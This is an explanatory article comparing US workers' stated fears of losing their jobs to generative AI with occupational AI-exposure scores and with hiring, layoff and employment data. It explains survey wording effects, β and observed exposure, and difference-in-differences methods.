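# Workers' Expectations of AI Job Loss, Compared with Exposure and Outcomes

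## What is compared when job fears are set against exposure and outcomes?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, economists, politicians and workers have argued over how many jobs generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) will eliminate. Researchers use three kinds of evidence. They survey workers about whether they expect to lose their jobs to AI. They estimate how many of the tasks in each occupation AI can do, which gives the occupation an exposure score. And they track hiring, layoffs and employment in payroll records and official statistics.

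Surveys of job fears, measures of AI exposure and data on job outcomes often give different results. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average worker in the United States put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at about one in five, and that workers in more exposed occupations put it higher. Yet layoffs and job advertisements in exposed occupations had not changed by a statistically detectable amount. Some workers may be mistaken, but the three measures can also differ without any of them being wrong, because a fear is a forecast about one's own future, an exposure score is a technical judgement about a list of tasks, and outcome data are a count of past events.

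### Probabilities and worries

Hartley and colleagues asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Each answer is an *expected displacement*, the probability a worker gives for losing their own job to AI within a stated period. Because it has a number and a deadline, researchers can check it once the period ends.

Other surveys ask respondents whether they agree with a statement of concern about AI and their job. Their answers measure *worry*, but don't show how likely they think job loss is. A 35-year-old with a mortgage and no savings might worry a great deal about a 5% risk, while a colleague six months from retirement might worry little about a 40% risk. Comparing the share of worried workers with a layoff rate therefore can't show that the share is too high.

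It also matters whose job the question is about. *Own-job fear* means expecting to lose one's own job; *general fear* means expecting losses in one's industry or the whole economy. A plumber can expect AI to eliminate a million office jobs and still feel safe in his own. Hartley and colleagues also asked for the probability that at least one coworker would lose their job to generative AI. Workers can give a higher answer to this question than for themselves even if they think everyone faces the same risk. Suppose a worker has ten coworkers and thinks everyone, herself included, has a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, she should answer 5% for herself and about 40% for her coworkers, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40.

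A worker who put her chance of losing her job to AI at 20% and then kept it has not been proved wrong. If 1,000 workers gave accurate estimates of 20% and their risks were independent, about 200 would lose their jobs. But if they mean there is a 20% chance that AI becomes good enough to replace their whole occupation, there is an 80% chance that none of them loses a job, and two years without losses are weak evidence about whether 20% was reasonable.

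The two years that workers are asked about have often not ended when their forecasts are compared with outcomes. Hartley and colleagues began asking people who use AI at work in early 2025 and asked other workers only in March 2026, so the two-year forecasts end between early 2027 and March 2028. Their data on workers leaving jobs end in November 2025, and their data on job advertisements end in February 2025. A worker who correctly expects to lose her job in late 2027 would therefore look wrong in all their data.

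Expectations can also change what people do before anything happens to their jobs. Hartley and colleagues point to earlier research in which workers adjusted their spending ahead of a feared layoff. But people who fear AI may differ from those who do not in age, pay and occupation, so a correlation between fear and saving, for example, does not show that fear causes saving. To test for causes, researchers use an *information experiment*, in which they tell a random half of the respondents a fact, such as a published forecast of job losses, and then compare the beliefs and plans of the two halves. Because the halves are random, a difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to hearing the fact.

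### What makes a job exposed

*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. The *β score*, devised by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, is the share of tasks that a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could let a worker finish in half the time, with tasks that need added software counted at half weight. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced *observed exposure* in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026). It combines the β ratings with records of what people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks that Claude automates and half weight to those where it assists a person. The two measures can differ on the same task. For example, authorising a drug refill counts as fully exposed on the β score, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

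In a Brookings review, *Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning* (2026), "exposure" covers occupations that AI may augment as well as those it may replace, so it does not show whether a worker will be helped or replaced. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) adds that exposure scores measure whether automating a task is technically feasible. They leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely employers are to automate the task, and how soon.

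Theory also suggests that exposure may not lead to job loss. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models a worker who divides her time among several tasks. If a technology does all of them moderately well, as a customer-service chatbot might, demand for her occupation falls. If it does only one of them very well, such as filing expense reports, she moves her time to the others. So of two occupations with the same average exposure, the one whose exposure is concentrated in a few tasks does better. Cheaper production may also let the firm grow and hire more workers of every kind, including those in exposed occupations. The paper therefore calls it "highly ambiguous" whether AI displaces an exposed occupation. A worker in a highly exposed job who expects little displacement is not necessarily complacent.

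### Layoffs and jobs never offered

Employment in an occupation can shrink because more people leave or because fewer people join. Economists call each departure a *separation*, whether the worker was dismissed, resigned or retired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who study American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, stress this distinction because more separations would suggest that existing workers are losing their jobs, while less hiring means fewer openings for newcomers.

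The survey question about one's own job covers only people who have one, so the probabilities reported for an occupation leave out anyone who was not hired. Missing out on a job may not raise measured unemployment either. As Anthropic points out, many young people looking for a first job have no occupation listed in the official household survey, and they may leave the labour force, take different work or go back to school.

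Monthly data can also miss layoffs. Hartley and colleagues track people who are employed one month and either unemployed or out of the labour force the next. The household survey they use asks about a single week near the middle of each month. A clerk who loses her job to AI on the 20th, as she predicted, and starts another on the 3rd of the next month is employed in both survey weeks, so she is counted in neither group. These monthly changes also don't show whether AI caused a job loss, so researchers have to infer it.

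### One invented occupation

Suppose there are 1,000 claims clerks. A language model could halve the time needed for half of their tasks, and the clerks expect, on average, 20% displacement over two years. Normally, 150 clerks leave over two years and employers hire 150 replacements. This time, AI lets the remaining staff handle more claims, so employers hire only 90 people. Employers make no extra layoffs and 150 clerks leave as usual, so the number of clerks falls to 940.

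| Measure | Reading | What the reading tells |
|---|---|---|
| β score | 50% | How much of the work AI could speed up, whoever keeps their job |
| Observed exposure | 12.5% | The result if clerks use Claude for half of the exposed tasks, always as an assistant, and all tasks take equal time |
| Expected displacement | 20% on average | What the clerks forecast for themselves, equivalent to 200 lost jobs |
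| Extra layoffs | 0 | No clerk lost a job to AI |
| Separations | 150 | The usual number left |
| Hires | 90 instead of 150 | 60 people did not get in |
| Employment | Down 6% | The occupation is smaller |
| Unemployment among former clerks | No change | The 60 were never clerks |

A reporter could truthfully write that no clerk had lost her job to AI, based on the layoff figures, or that AI had eliminated 60 clerks' jobs, based on the payroll figures. Only the extra layoffs bear directly on the clerks' forecast, because they concern the same people and the same event. If the two years are up, 0 extra layoffs against an expected 200 is evidence against the forecast, subject to the caution about shared risk. The 60 missing hires don't support the forecast, but they are a real loss that a count of layoffs leaves out.

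### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

We can be certain what caused the clerks' decline only because the example is invented. Real employers also hire less when interest rates rise or sales fall. To allow for this, economists compare how outcomes changed in more exposed and less exposed jobs after a given date, here the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is called a *difference-in-differences* comparison.

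Suppose that employment fell 6% among clerks but stayed level among care assistants, whose work AI hardly affects. The difference is 6 percentage points. If a recession had lowered both figures by a further 4 points, employment would have fallen 10% among clerks and 4% among care assistants, and the difference would still be 6 points. The change among care assistants stands in for what would have happened to clerks without AI.

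Hartley and colleagues do the same with some 85 groups of occupations at once, and treat exposure as a dose that can be large or small. In words, their equation is:

*outcome = the occupation's own usual level + a level common to all occupations that month + b × exposure (counted only after ChatGPT's release) + noise*

The number they want is *b*, the extra change that goes with extra exposure.

This comparison assumes what economists call parallel trends, meaning that without ChatGPT, more and less exposed occupations would have followed the same path. The assumption can fail because occupations differ in other ways that could also affect their paths. Brookings lists several, including pandemic hiring sprees, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Researchers can check the years before 2022 for signs that the trends already differed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues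 found that exposed occupations had boomed relative to others during the pandemic and then slipped back, which is one reason they present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

A comparison can also miss a small but real effect. Anthropic estimates that its own comparison could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among the most exposed workers. It would not reliably detect a much smaller rise, so a finding of "no significant effect" does not rule one out.

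### A gap between occupations is not a total

Even a comparison that meets the assumption gives only a relative result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the results as a fall of about 11% in the more exposed occupations and a rise of about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% shortfall. Growth in the less exposed occupations accounts for nearly half of the 21-point gap between the two changes.

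A more serious problem is that AI may also affect the comparison group, so the gap between the two groups may not reflect total job losses. The example of the clerks, with its 60 missing hires, can be extended by comparing them with 1,000 care assistants. If AI doesn't affect the care assistants, the gap is 6 percentage points and the two occupations together lose 60 jobs. If all 60 would-be clerks become additional care assistants, employment there rises 6%, the gap doubles to 12 points, and there is no overall loss. If AI instead leads anxious households to cut their spending, and employers of care assistants also cut 60 jobs as a result, the gap disappears even though 120 jobs have been lost.

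Economists call this the missing intercept. Benjamin Moll sets out the algebra in his lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*. Applied to jobs, the change in an occupation's jobs depends on its own exposure, with strength *b*, and on the average exposure of the whole economy, with strength *g*. The effect on the economy is *b + g*. But average exposure is the same for every occupation, so the term for the common monthly level absorbs *g* and the comparison recovers only *b*. That term also absorbs responses by governments and central banks, as Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) note in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*. Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, gives the example of a concert, where a person who stands up sees better than the person behind, but it does not follow that everybody would see better if everybody stood.

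Something like the second case with the care assistants happens in real firms. Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI reduced employment in highly exposed occupations relative to others, but that higher productivity raised employment across all occupations, so the overall effect on jobs was small. Their measure of AI runs from 2010 to 2023 and so mostly predates generative AI.

Comparing more and less exposed groups leaves out effects common to both, and an older dispute over competition from Chinese imports shows how much that omission can matter. Economists compared American regions that were more and less exposed to the imports, scaled up the difference, and estimated that roughly 1.5 million manufacturing jobs were lost between 1990 and 2007. Later researchers used models of the whole economy to include the omitted effects. By Albrecht's account, one team found a loss of 2.2 million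 jobs and another a gain of about 1.5 million. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its own work on AI. If unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, its method would not attribute the rise to AI.

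## How many workers expect to lose their job to AI?

Published figures for the United States range from about 5% of workers to more than half of all adults. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters ask for a probability, some ask whether people worry, and some ask about everyone in the household.

### An average of 20%, with half the answers near zero

Hartley and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys online in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, with 25,146 respondents supplied by the survey company Dynata. They asked for the "probability (0-100%) that you will lose your job due to generative AI" over the next two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who use generative AI at work, and 18% among those who don't.

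Far fewer than 25,146 people answered that question, because the researchers left it out of the first wave and didn't ask non-users until March 2026. Even then, the questionnaire ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. The 18% for non-users comes from that single wave, which had perhaps 4,200 respondents, including users, if the waves were of equal size. Without an earlier figure for non-users, the survey can't show whether expected displacement has risen across the whole workforce. Leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI may have raised the average slightly, since they would presumably have given low answers.

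The average also describes very few workers. Among non-users, 53% put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of users. Somewhat more than a third of workers use generative AI on the job, so about half of all workers put their risk below 5%. The median answer is therefore around 5%, and it would be wrong to say that the typical worker sees a one-in-five chance of losing her job to AI. Workers who answered 5% or more must average well above 20% to bring the overall average to about 20%. Among non-users, this group is 47% of workers and must average between 33% and 38%, depending on whether the low answers were closer to 5% or to 0%. Among users, 10% put their risk above 50%.

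Some of the high answers may overstate workers' expectations. A respondent who types 50 might believe the odds are even or might have no idea. Naming a cause can also make it seem more likely. Hartley and colleagues cite estimates that American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at between 13% and 18% a year. If the risk is the same each year, that comes to between 24% and 33% over two years. The 20 points they assign to AI would make up most of that, leaving little for recessions, failing employers and other causes. Workers may see their risks that way, but the estimates come from different surveys, and it seems at least as likely that being asked about AI leads people to give it more weight than they would unprompted.

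### Worry has risen

When a pollster repeats a question, the change in answers can be informative even if the level is hard to interpret. The main American series have all gone up.

The sharpest rise is in the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang added questions to a monthly survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as concern. The share of concerned workers rose from 5% to just over 10% in a year. A broader measure, which adds workers who fear lower wages and those who are considering other work and feel unable to adapt to AI, rose from about 11% to 18%.

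The cutoff keeps these shares low, since a worker who answers 3 counts as unconcerned. Surveying only household heads may also affect them, because it leaves out many young adults who live with their parents. Neither explains the increase, since both were the same in the two years. Part of the increase came from the most educated respondents. In 2024 no respondent with a doctorate or a professional degree was concerned. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and more than 11% of those with professional degrees were. A panel of 1,300 can't contain many people with either degree, so those two figures are imprecise.

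Gallup, the polling company, has a longer series. Since 2017 it has asked employed adults whether they are worried "personally, in the near future" that their job "will become obsolete because of technology". The share who were worried was 13% in 2017, between 15% and 17% in the next three polls, and 22% in August 2023 (Gallup, 2023). It was 27% in August 2026, up seven points in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

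Gallup has never mentioned AI in this question. Between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about one worker in seven was already worried about technology, presumably robots and self-service tills. Perhaps half of today's 27% would therefore have been worried without generative AI. The sample is also small, as Gallup (2026) interviewed 507 employed adults by telephone, with a margin of error of up to 6 points. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the seven-point rise since then is close to the most that chance could produce, but the doubling since 2017 is well beyond that.

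College graduates account for nearly all of the first jump. In Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023), the share of worried graduates rose from 8% to 20% in two years, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24%. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, and by 2026 workers without degrees were no longer the more worried group. The Malaysian news agency Bernama's report on the latest poll, *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), gives 29% for graduates and 25% for everyone else, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 507. Worry now varies more by age than by education. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's report on the same poll, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), gives 34% for workers under 45 and 19% for those 45 and over.

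Sputnik also reports that 24% were worried about being laid off. It is slightly odd that this is lower than the 27% for obsolescence, because layoffs can happen for any reason, and anyone who expects technology to cost them their job soon should worry about layoffs too. The layoff figure was also lower in 2023, at 20% against 22%. Some workers evidently take "obsolete" to mean something slower or vaguer than dismissal, such as skills losing their value or a job that nobody will fill after they leave, so the 27% can't be read as the share who expect to be dismissed.

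### The same beliefs, different percentages

In a separate survey in February 2026, Gallup asked workers how likely they were to lose their job, as well as whether they worried about it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the survey showed growing alarm about new technologies replacing jobs. According to the news site LatestLY, 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. People can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely, and fewer workers said yes to this question than to the one about worry, even though five years is longer than "the near future".

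The wording of a survey question can by itself greatly change the share of workers who say they expect to lose their job to AI. Suppose that of 100 workers, 50 put their chance of losing their job to AI at 2%, 25 put it at 20%, 15 at 40% and 10 at 80%. The average is 20%, and the spread is roughly like that of the answers Hartley and colleagues collected. If a pollster asks "Will AI take your job?", the 10 workers who think it more likely than not will probably say yes. If the question is "Is there a real risk that AI will take your job?", all 50 who put the risk at 20% or more might say yes. Both results, 10% and 50%, would accurately reflect the same workers' expectations.

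The lowest figure of 2026 comes from a question of the first type. In *Ipsos' Groundwork Collaborative Survey (2026)*, conducted from 11 to 16 June for a progressive economic policy group, 1,309 employed Americans chose the statement closest to their view of AI and their own job. Only 6% chose "AI will replace my job". Another 34% thought AI was unlikely to replace their job and would improve it, 24% thought it would make the job harder or less satisfying without replacing it, and 34% thought it would have no effect. The first statement has no deadline, which should lead more people to choose it, but it uses "will" rather than "might", so a worker who sees a 30% risk has to choose another statement. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) breaks this result down by race, with 12% of Black workers expecting AI to replace their job, three times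 the share of white workers.

In the same month, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults found that 53% worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Including the rest of the household makes a large difference. If 27% of workers worry about their own job, as in Gallup's poll, and partners worry independently of each other, at least one partner will be worried in 47% of two-earner couples. Retired people can also say yes on behalf of a working spouse or child. The 53% may include people who worry only slightly, since the 37% who said they were not worried said they did not worry "at all". Answers differed little by age, gender or education, but 61% of Democrats were worried, compared with 47% of Republicans, so some respondents were probably expressing a view of AI in general as well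 as of the jobs in their household.

Survey questions can also pick up fears that have little to do with AI. *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026), from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, reports that 58% of workers in a survey by the testing company ETS and The Harris Poll fear becoming obsolete because they lack the skills they need. That is more than double Gallup's figure from the same month. Both surveys used the word "obsolete", but Gallup applied it to the worker's job, while ETS and Harris applied it to the worker, who can lack skills for many reasons. ETS sells tests and credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

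Comparable figures from other countries are hard to find. Hartley and colleagues ran similar surveys in 13 other countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, but report only how many workers use AI there. In a British poll from August 2025, half of adults were concerned about AI's impact on their job, according to a Guardian report that the blog prorevnews (2025) excerpted. "Impact" covers changes to pay and conditions as well as dismissal, so this figure isn't comparable with the American figures for expected job loss.

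The table groups the American results by whose job the question was about. Several results are about general fear, and two of these come from polls of the whole adult population, one reported by Reuters (2025) and one conducted by the Pew Research Center (2026).

| Whose job | What respondents said | Horizon | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | AI will replace my job (one of five statements) | None | June 2026 | 6% | Ipsos |
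| Own | Worried about losing my job to AI (4 or 5 out of 5) | None | December 2025 | Just over 10% | Boston Fed |
| Own | Technology is likely to eliminate my job | Five years | February 2026 | 18% | LatestLY, on a Gallup survey |
| Own | Probability of losing my job to generative AI | Two years | 2025 to March 2026 | 20% on average | Hartley and colleagues |
| Own | Worried that technology will make my job obsolete | "Near future" | August 2026 | 27% | Saad, for Gallup |
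| Own | Afraid of becoming obsolete for lack of skills | Not reported | Published August 2026 | 58% | Ohio Manufacturers' Association |
| Own or household member's | Worried that AI could put one of us out of work | Not reported | June 2026 | 53% | Reuters |
| Own industry's | Expect AI-related layoffs or fewer workers | Not reported | December 2025 | 60% | Boston Fed |
| Whole economy's | AI will make work worse, by eliminating jobs and adding pressure | None | June 2026 | 67% | Ipsos |
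| Whole country's | Concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | None | August 2025 | 71% | Reuters |
| Whole country's | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 20 years | June 2026 | 71% | Pew Research Center |

Every row shows a percentage of respondents except the Hartley and colleagues row, which shows the average probability that workers gave. That average falls in the middle of the own-job results, but this is partly a coincidence. The average would be the same if every worker had answered exactly 20%, and then nobody would think they were likely to lose their job.

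### Why workers fear more for others than for themselves

At most 27% of workers in any of these surveys except the ETS poll fear for their own job, while 60% to 71% of respondents expect or fear losses in their industry or the country. The gap appears even within single surveys, so it isn't due to asking different people. In the Boston Fed survey, 10% were concerned about their own job and 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In the Groundwork poll, 6% said AI would replace their own job, 28% said it was having a negative effect on their line of work, and 67% said it would make work worse across the economy.

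A gap of this kind can appear even when everybody is right. If AI is going to eliminate 5,000 of an industry's 100,000 jobs, every worker there should expect the industry to employ fewer people. Yet each faces only a 5% risk of losing their job, and probably few would call themselves worried.

An industry can also shrink through reduced hiring alone, as in the invented example of the claims clerks, so a worker can expect the industry to employ fewer people and still feel safe. Expectations can also differ because an industry contains many occupations. A lorry driver may think that AI will replace the people who plan his routes and send out the invoices but won't replace him, and he may be right. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the Boston Fed found only 3% concerned about their own job, while 65% expected layoffs or fewer jobs in the industry. In educational services, the figures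 were 2% and 30%.

More than half of the workers in firm services and leisure services, two of the three industries with the most concern about layoffs, also expected AI to create new positions in their industry. The 60% includes people who expect some workers to be laid off and others to be hired, so it isn't the share who expect fewer jobs overall.

The wording of the questions widens the gap further. Respondents to the Groundwork poll had only two statements to choose from, and 67% chose the one saying that AI would make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers" over the one saying that it would free up time from repetitive tasks. Anyone who expected more pressure but no job losses would still have had to pick the first of these. Pew asked about the next 20 years, by which time many of today's workers will have retired, so a 55-year-old can expect far fewer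 jobs in 2046 without fearing for her own. Pew's figure was 64% in August 2024, so general fear has been rising alongside fear for one's own job.

Workers also know their own jobs firsthand, including the difficult customers and undocumented exceptions a chatbot would have to handle, but they learn about other people's jobs largely from the news, which has been full of layoffs. Reuters noted that its June poll followed a wave of cuts that companies had linked to AI, including the software firm Intuit's plan to lay off 17% of its staff. If firsthand knowledge makes people better judges, they are right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else. It could equally make them overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

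Optimism about oneself may also play a part, since people tend to rate their own chances of illness or divorce below those of others like them. The figures above can't settle this, because none compares a worker's own risk with the risk to people who do the same work. A better survey would ask accountants, for example, how likely they are to lose their own job to AI within two years, and what share of all accountants will. In a representative sample, the two averages should be about equal. If accountants gave themselves 10% on average and their occupation 25%, they would be too optimistic about themselves, too pessimistic about accountants, or both.

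Hartley and colleagues came close to this in March 2026 with their question about coworkers. They don't report the answers, which would be hard to interpret without knowing how many coworkers each person has.

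## How is a job's exposure to AI measured?

Researchers build exposure scores from written descriptions of occupations. They judge what AI could do with each part of a description, then average the judgements. Most use the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation. Workers who estimate their own chance of losing their job to AI can draw on what they know about their employer, their customers and themselves, which the scores don't include.

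### From a list of tasks to a β score

The β score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who worked from 19,265 O*NET tasks in 1,016 occupations. One task of a gambling cage worker, for example, is to cash cheques and process credit card advances. Human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 sorted the work into three classes:

- E1: a language model on its own could cut the time needed by at least half, without loss of quality.
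- E2: the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could.
- E0: neither could.

Quality counts as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". It also makes the classes coarse, because a task that a model speeds up by 45% scores the same as one it can't help with at all.

They then combined the classes into a strict, a middle and a loose score for each occupation:

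*α = share of E1 tasks*

*β = share of E1 tasks + ½ × share of E2 tasks*

*ζ = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks*

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, has an α of 3/10, or 0.3. Its β is (3 + ½ × 4)/10, or 0.5. Its ζ, which some later papers write as γ, is (3 + 4)/10, or 0.7.

Occupations with the same β can differ in how many of their tasks AI could speed up, and when. An occupation with ten tasks, all rated E2, has a β of 0.5, and all of its work could change once somebody builds the software. An occupation with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks also has a β of 0.5, but half of its work could change now and the rest would stay the same. Under the model by Hampole and colleagues, these two occupations could fare quite differently.

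A job's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. In their main scores, Eloundou and colleagues counted tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice as heavily as "supplemental" ones. If the three E1 tasks in the example were core and the other seven supplemental, β would be (6 + 2)/13, or 0.62, even though AI's capabilities would be the same.

Averaged over all occupations, the human ratings gave an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. E2 tasks contributed 0.16 of the 0.30, so more than half of the average β score depended on software that companies might build. The study's best-known result also uses β, and so includes tasks that need this software: 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed.

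### Adding what people use AI for

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) calculates Anthropic's observed exposure. It counts a task as covered only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appeared often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Tasks where Claude only assists count half as much. The paper then averages across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the working time it takes, which β does not take into account.

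Suppose workers in the ten-task occupation spend equal time on each task and use Claude for three of the seven exposed tasks, automating one and getting help with the other two. The automated task counts as 1 and the other two count as ½ each, so observed exposure is (1 + ½ + ½)/10, or 0.2, compared with a β of 0.5.

Gaps of this size are normal. Anthropic estimates that a language model could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33%. Part of the gap arises because E2 tasks appear to count in full toward the 94%, as they do in ζ, while assistance counts at half toward the 33%. Much of the rest is probably due to slow adoption. Massenkoff and McCrory mention legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to check the output, as well as things the models can't yet do. Their usage data also cover only one company's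 product, so a task that millions of people do with ChatGPT but few do with Claude would show little AI use.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, 75%, because people use Claude heavily for coding. An occupation could score at most 50% if Claude only assisted with its tasks, so much of the programmers' score must come from automated use. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Many businesses have built Claude into their customer service systems, and Anthropic treats such use as a sign of automation. Data entry keyers come third at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely to reach the minimum.

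The 2023 ratings fit later use fairly well, since only 3% of Claude use was for tasks rated E0. But this is a weak test because people can't use Claude much for tasks it does badly, and the test reveals little about the E1 and E2 tasks that nobody uses Claude for. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) adds that a score based partly on theoretical ratings can't be independent evidence of how widely workers have adopted AI.

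Observed exposure agrees slightly with employment projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For every 10-point increase in exposure, projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such link for β alone. Since the projections are themselves guesses about the future, this shows only that two sets of analysts tend to agree.

### Abilities instead of tasks

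Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their 2021 exposure index from human abilities. They took the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe jobs, from speech recognition to explosive strength, and used a crowd-sourced survey to judge which of them AI can match (Sanzenbacher 2026, *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*). An occupation's score depends on which abilities the job needs and how much it needs each one.

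*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses a similar mapping and gives AI a score of 0.95 out of 1 for written comprehension and 0.10 for manual dexterity. A job that relied 80% on comprehension and 20% on dexterity would score 0.78, and one with the proportions reversed would score 0.27.

Scoring jobs by the abilities they require can capture AI that recognises speech or images, which a study of language models may miss. However, this method does not test whether AI can do the specific tasks in a job. A judge's job will score high because it requires a lot of written comprehension, even if the law allows only a human to pass sentence.

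Digital Planet, a research initiative at Tufts University, combines three older measures into one index from 0 to 100. It gives the most weight to the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, averaging the human and GPT-4 scores. The second most heavily weighted measure is how many tasks suit machine learning, for instance because they have well-defined inputs and outputs, and the third is the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Digital Planet sets the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination that best captures how the measures vary across occupations. The weights therefore reflect patterns among the three measures, not data on job losses.

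Web and digital interface designers score 100 on this index, and two mining occupations score 0. The index came out in 2026, but its inputs are several years older. Sanzenbacher uses the index to study whether older workers leave exposed jobs early.

### Scores for AI agents

None of those inputs was designed for AI agents, systems that receive a goal, plan the steps, use software tools and return finished work. Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters to imagine a language model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. Their scores reflect what informed people thought possible in early 2023. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

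The simplest fix is to keep the old classes but redefine them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) redefines them for the agents of 2026. It also has the rating model use retrieved evidence about AI, so that the score depends less on the model's prior assumptions about what AI can do.

Gupta and Kumar tried to measure whether an agent could take over a whole workflow. For each task they multiply four numbers: its importance to the job, AI's ability to do it, the degree to which an agent could finish it without handing it back to a person, and the level of adoption in a given city and year. An occupation's score is the sum of these products. They estimate the third number by searching task descriptions for keywords such as "negotiate", which lowers it by 25%. A task like consulting clients to resolve problems is not penalized because its description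 contains none of the keywords, a weakness Gupta and Kumar acknowledge.

The study assumes an adoption curve for each city, loosely anchored to business surveys. It puts adoption in 2026 at about 0.75 in the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.41 in New York, so the same job scores nearly twice as high in San Francisco. It projects that 93% of the 236 occupations studied will pass its threshold for moderate risk, 0.35, in the Bay Area by 2030. The highest scores it reports are only 0.43 to 0.47. If adoption turned out a little over a quarter lower than assumed, even those occupations would fall below the threshold, so the 93% figure depends more on the assumed curve than on the jobs themselves.

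Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, look further ahead and ask which tasks developers could train AI to do. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it does well. That works best if a computer can simulate the setting and check the result. A language model scored 17,951 O*NET tasks on eight such features, from 1 to 10. The task's score is:

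*(average of the eight features − 1) ÷ 9 × 100*

A task with an average rating of 7 gets a score of 67. Tasks that need a human body (44% of all tasks) get zero, so the index doesn't cover robots. Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76.

Some jobs with a low β look much less safe on this index. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators have a low β because they work with little text, but their results are easy to verify and their instruments give immediate feedback. Chief executives and musicians have a high β but a low score on this index, because it is hard to say what counts as a good result. Whether anybody will pay to build the training software is a separate question, because a developer needs many workers doing the same task to recover the cost.

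Researchers can also test AI agents on real work instead of using ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index. In 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of its sample of real remote-work projects to an acceptable standard. That result is already out of date, but researchers can rerun tests like this whenever a new model appears.

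### How far the rankings agree

| Measure | What it scores | Three highest occupations |
|---|---|---|
| β, human raters | Tasks, for the language models of early 2023 | Survey researchers; writers and authors; interpreters and translators |
| β, rated by GPT-4 | The same | Mathematicians; blockchain engineers; court reporters |
| Observed exposure | The same ratings, plus use of Claude | Computer programmers; customer service representatives; data entry keyers |
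| Digital Planet | A blend of three older measures | Web and digital interface designers; web developers; database architects |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Whether developers could train AI to do the tasks | Data entry keyers; proofreaders; payroll clerks |

Only data entry keyers appear twice. Older measures differ even more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that an index Michael Webb built from patents puts engineering jobs at the top. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's index of "computerisation" instead picks out formulaic work such as telemarketing and insurance underwriting.

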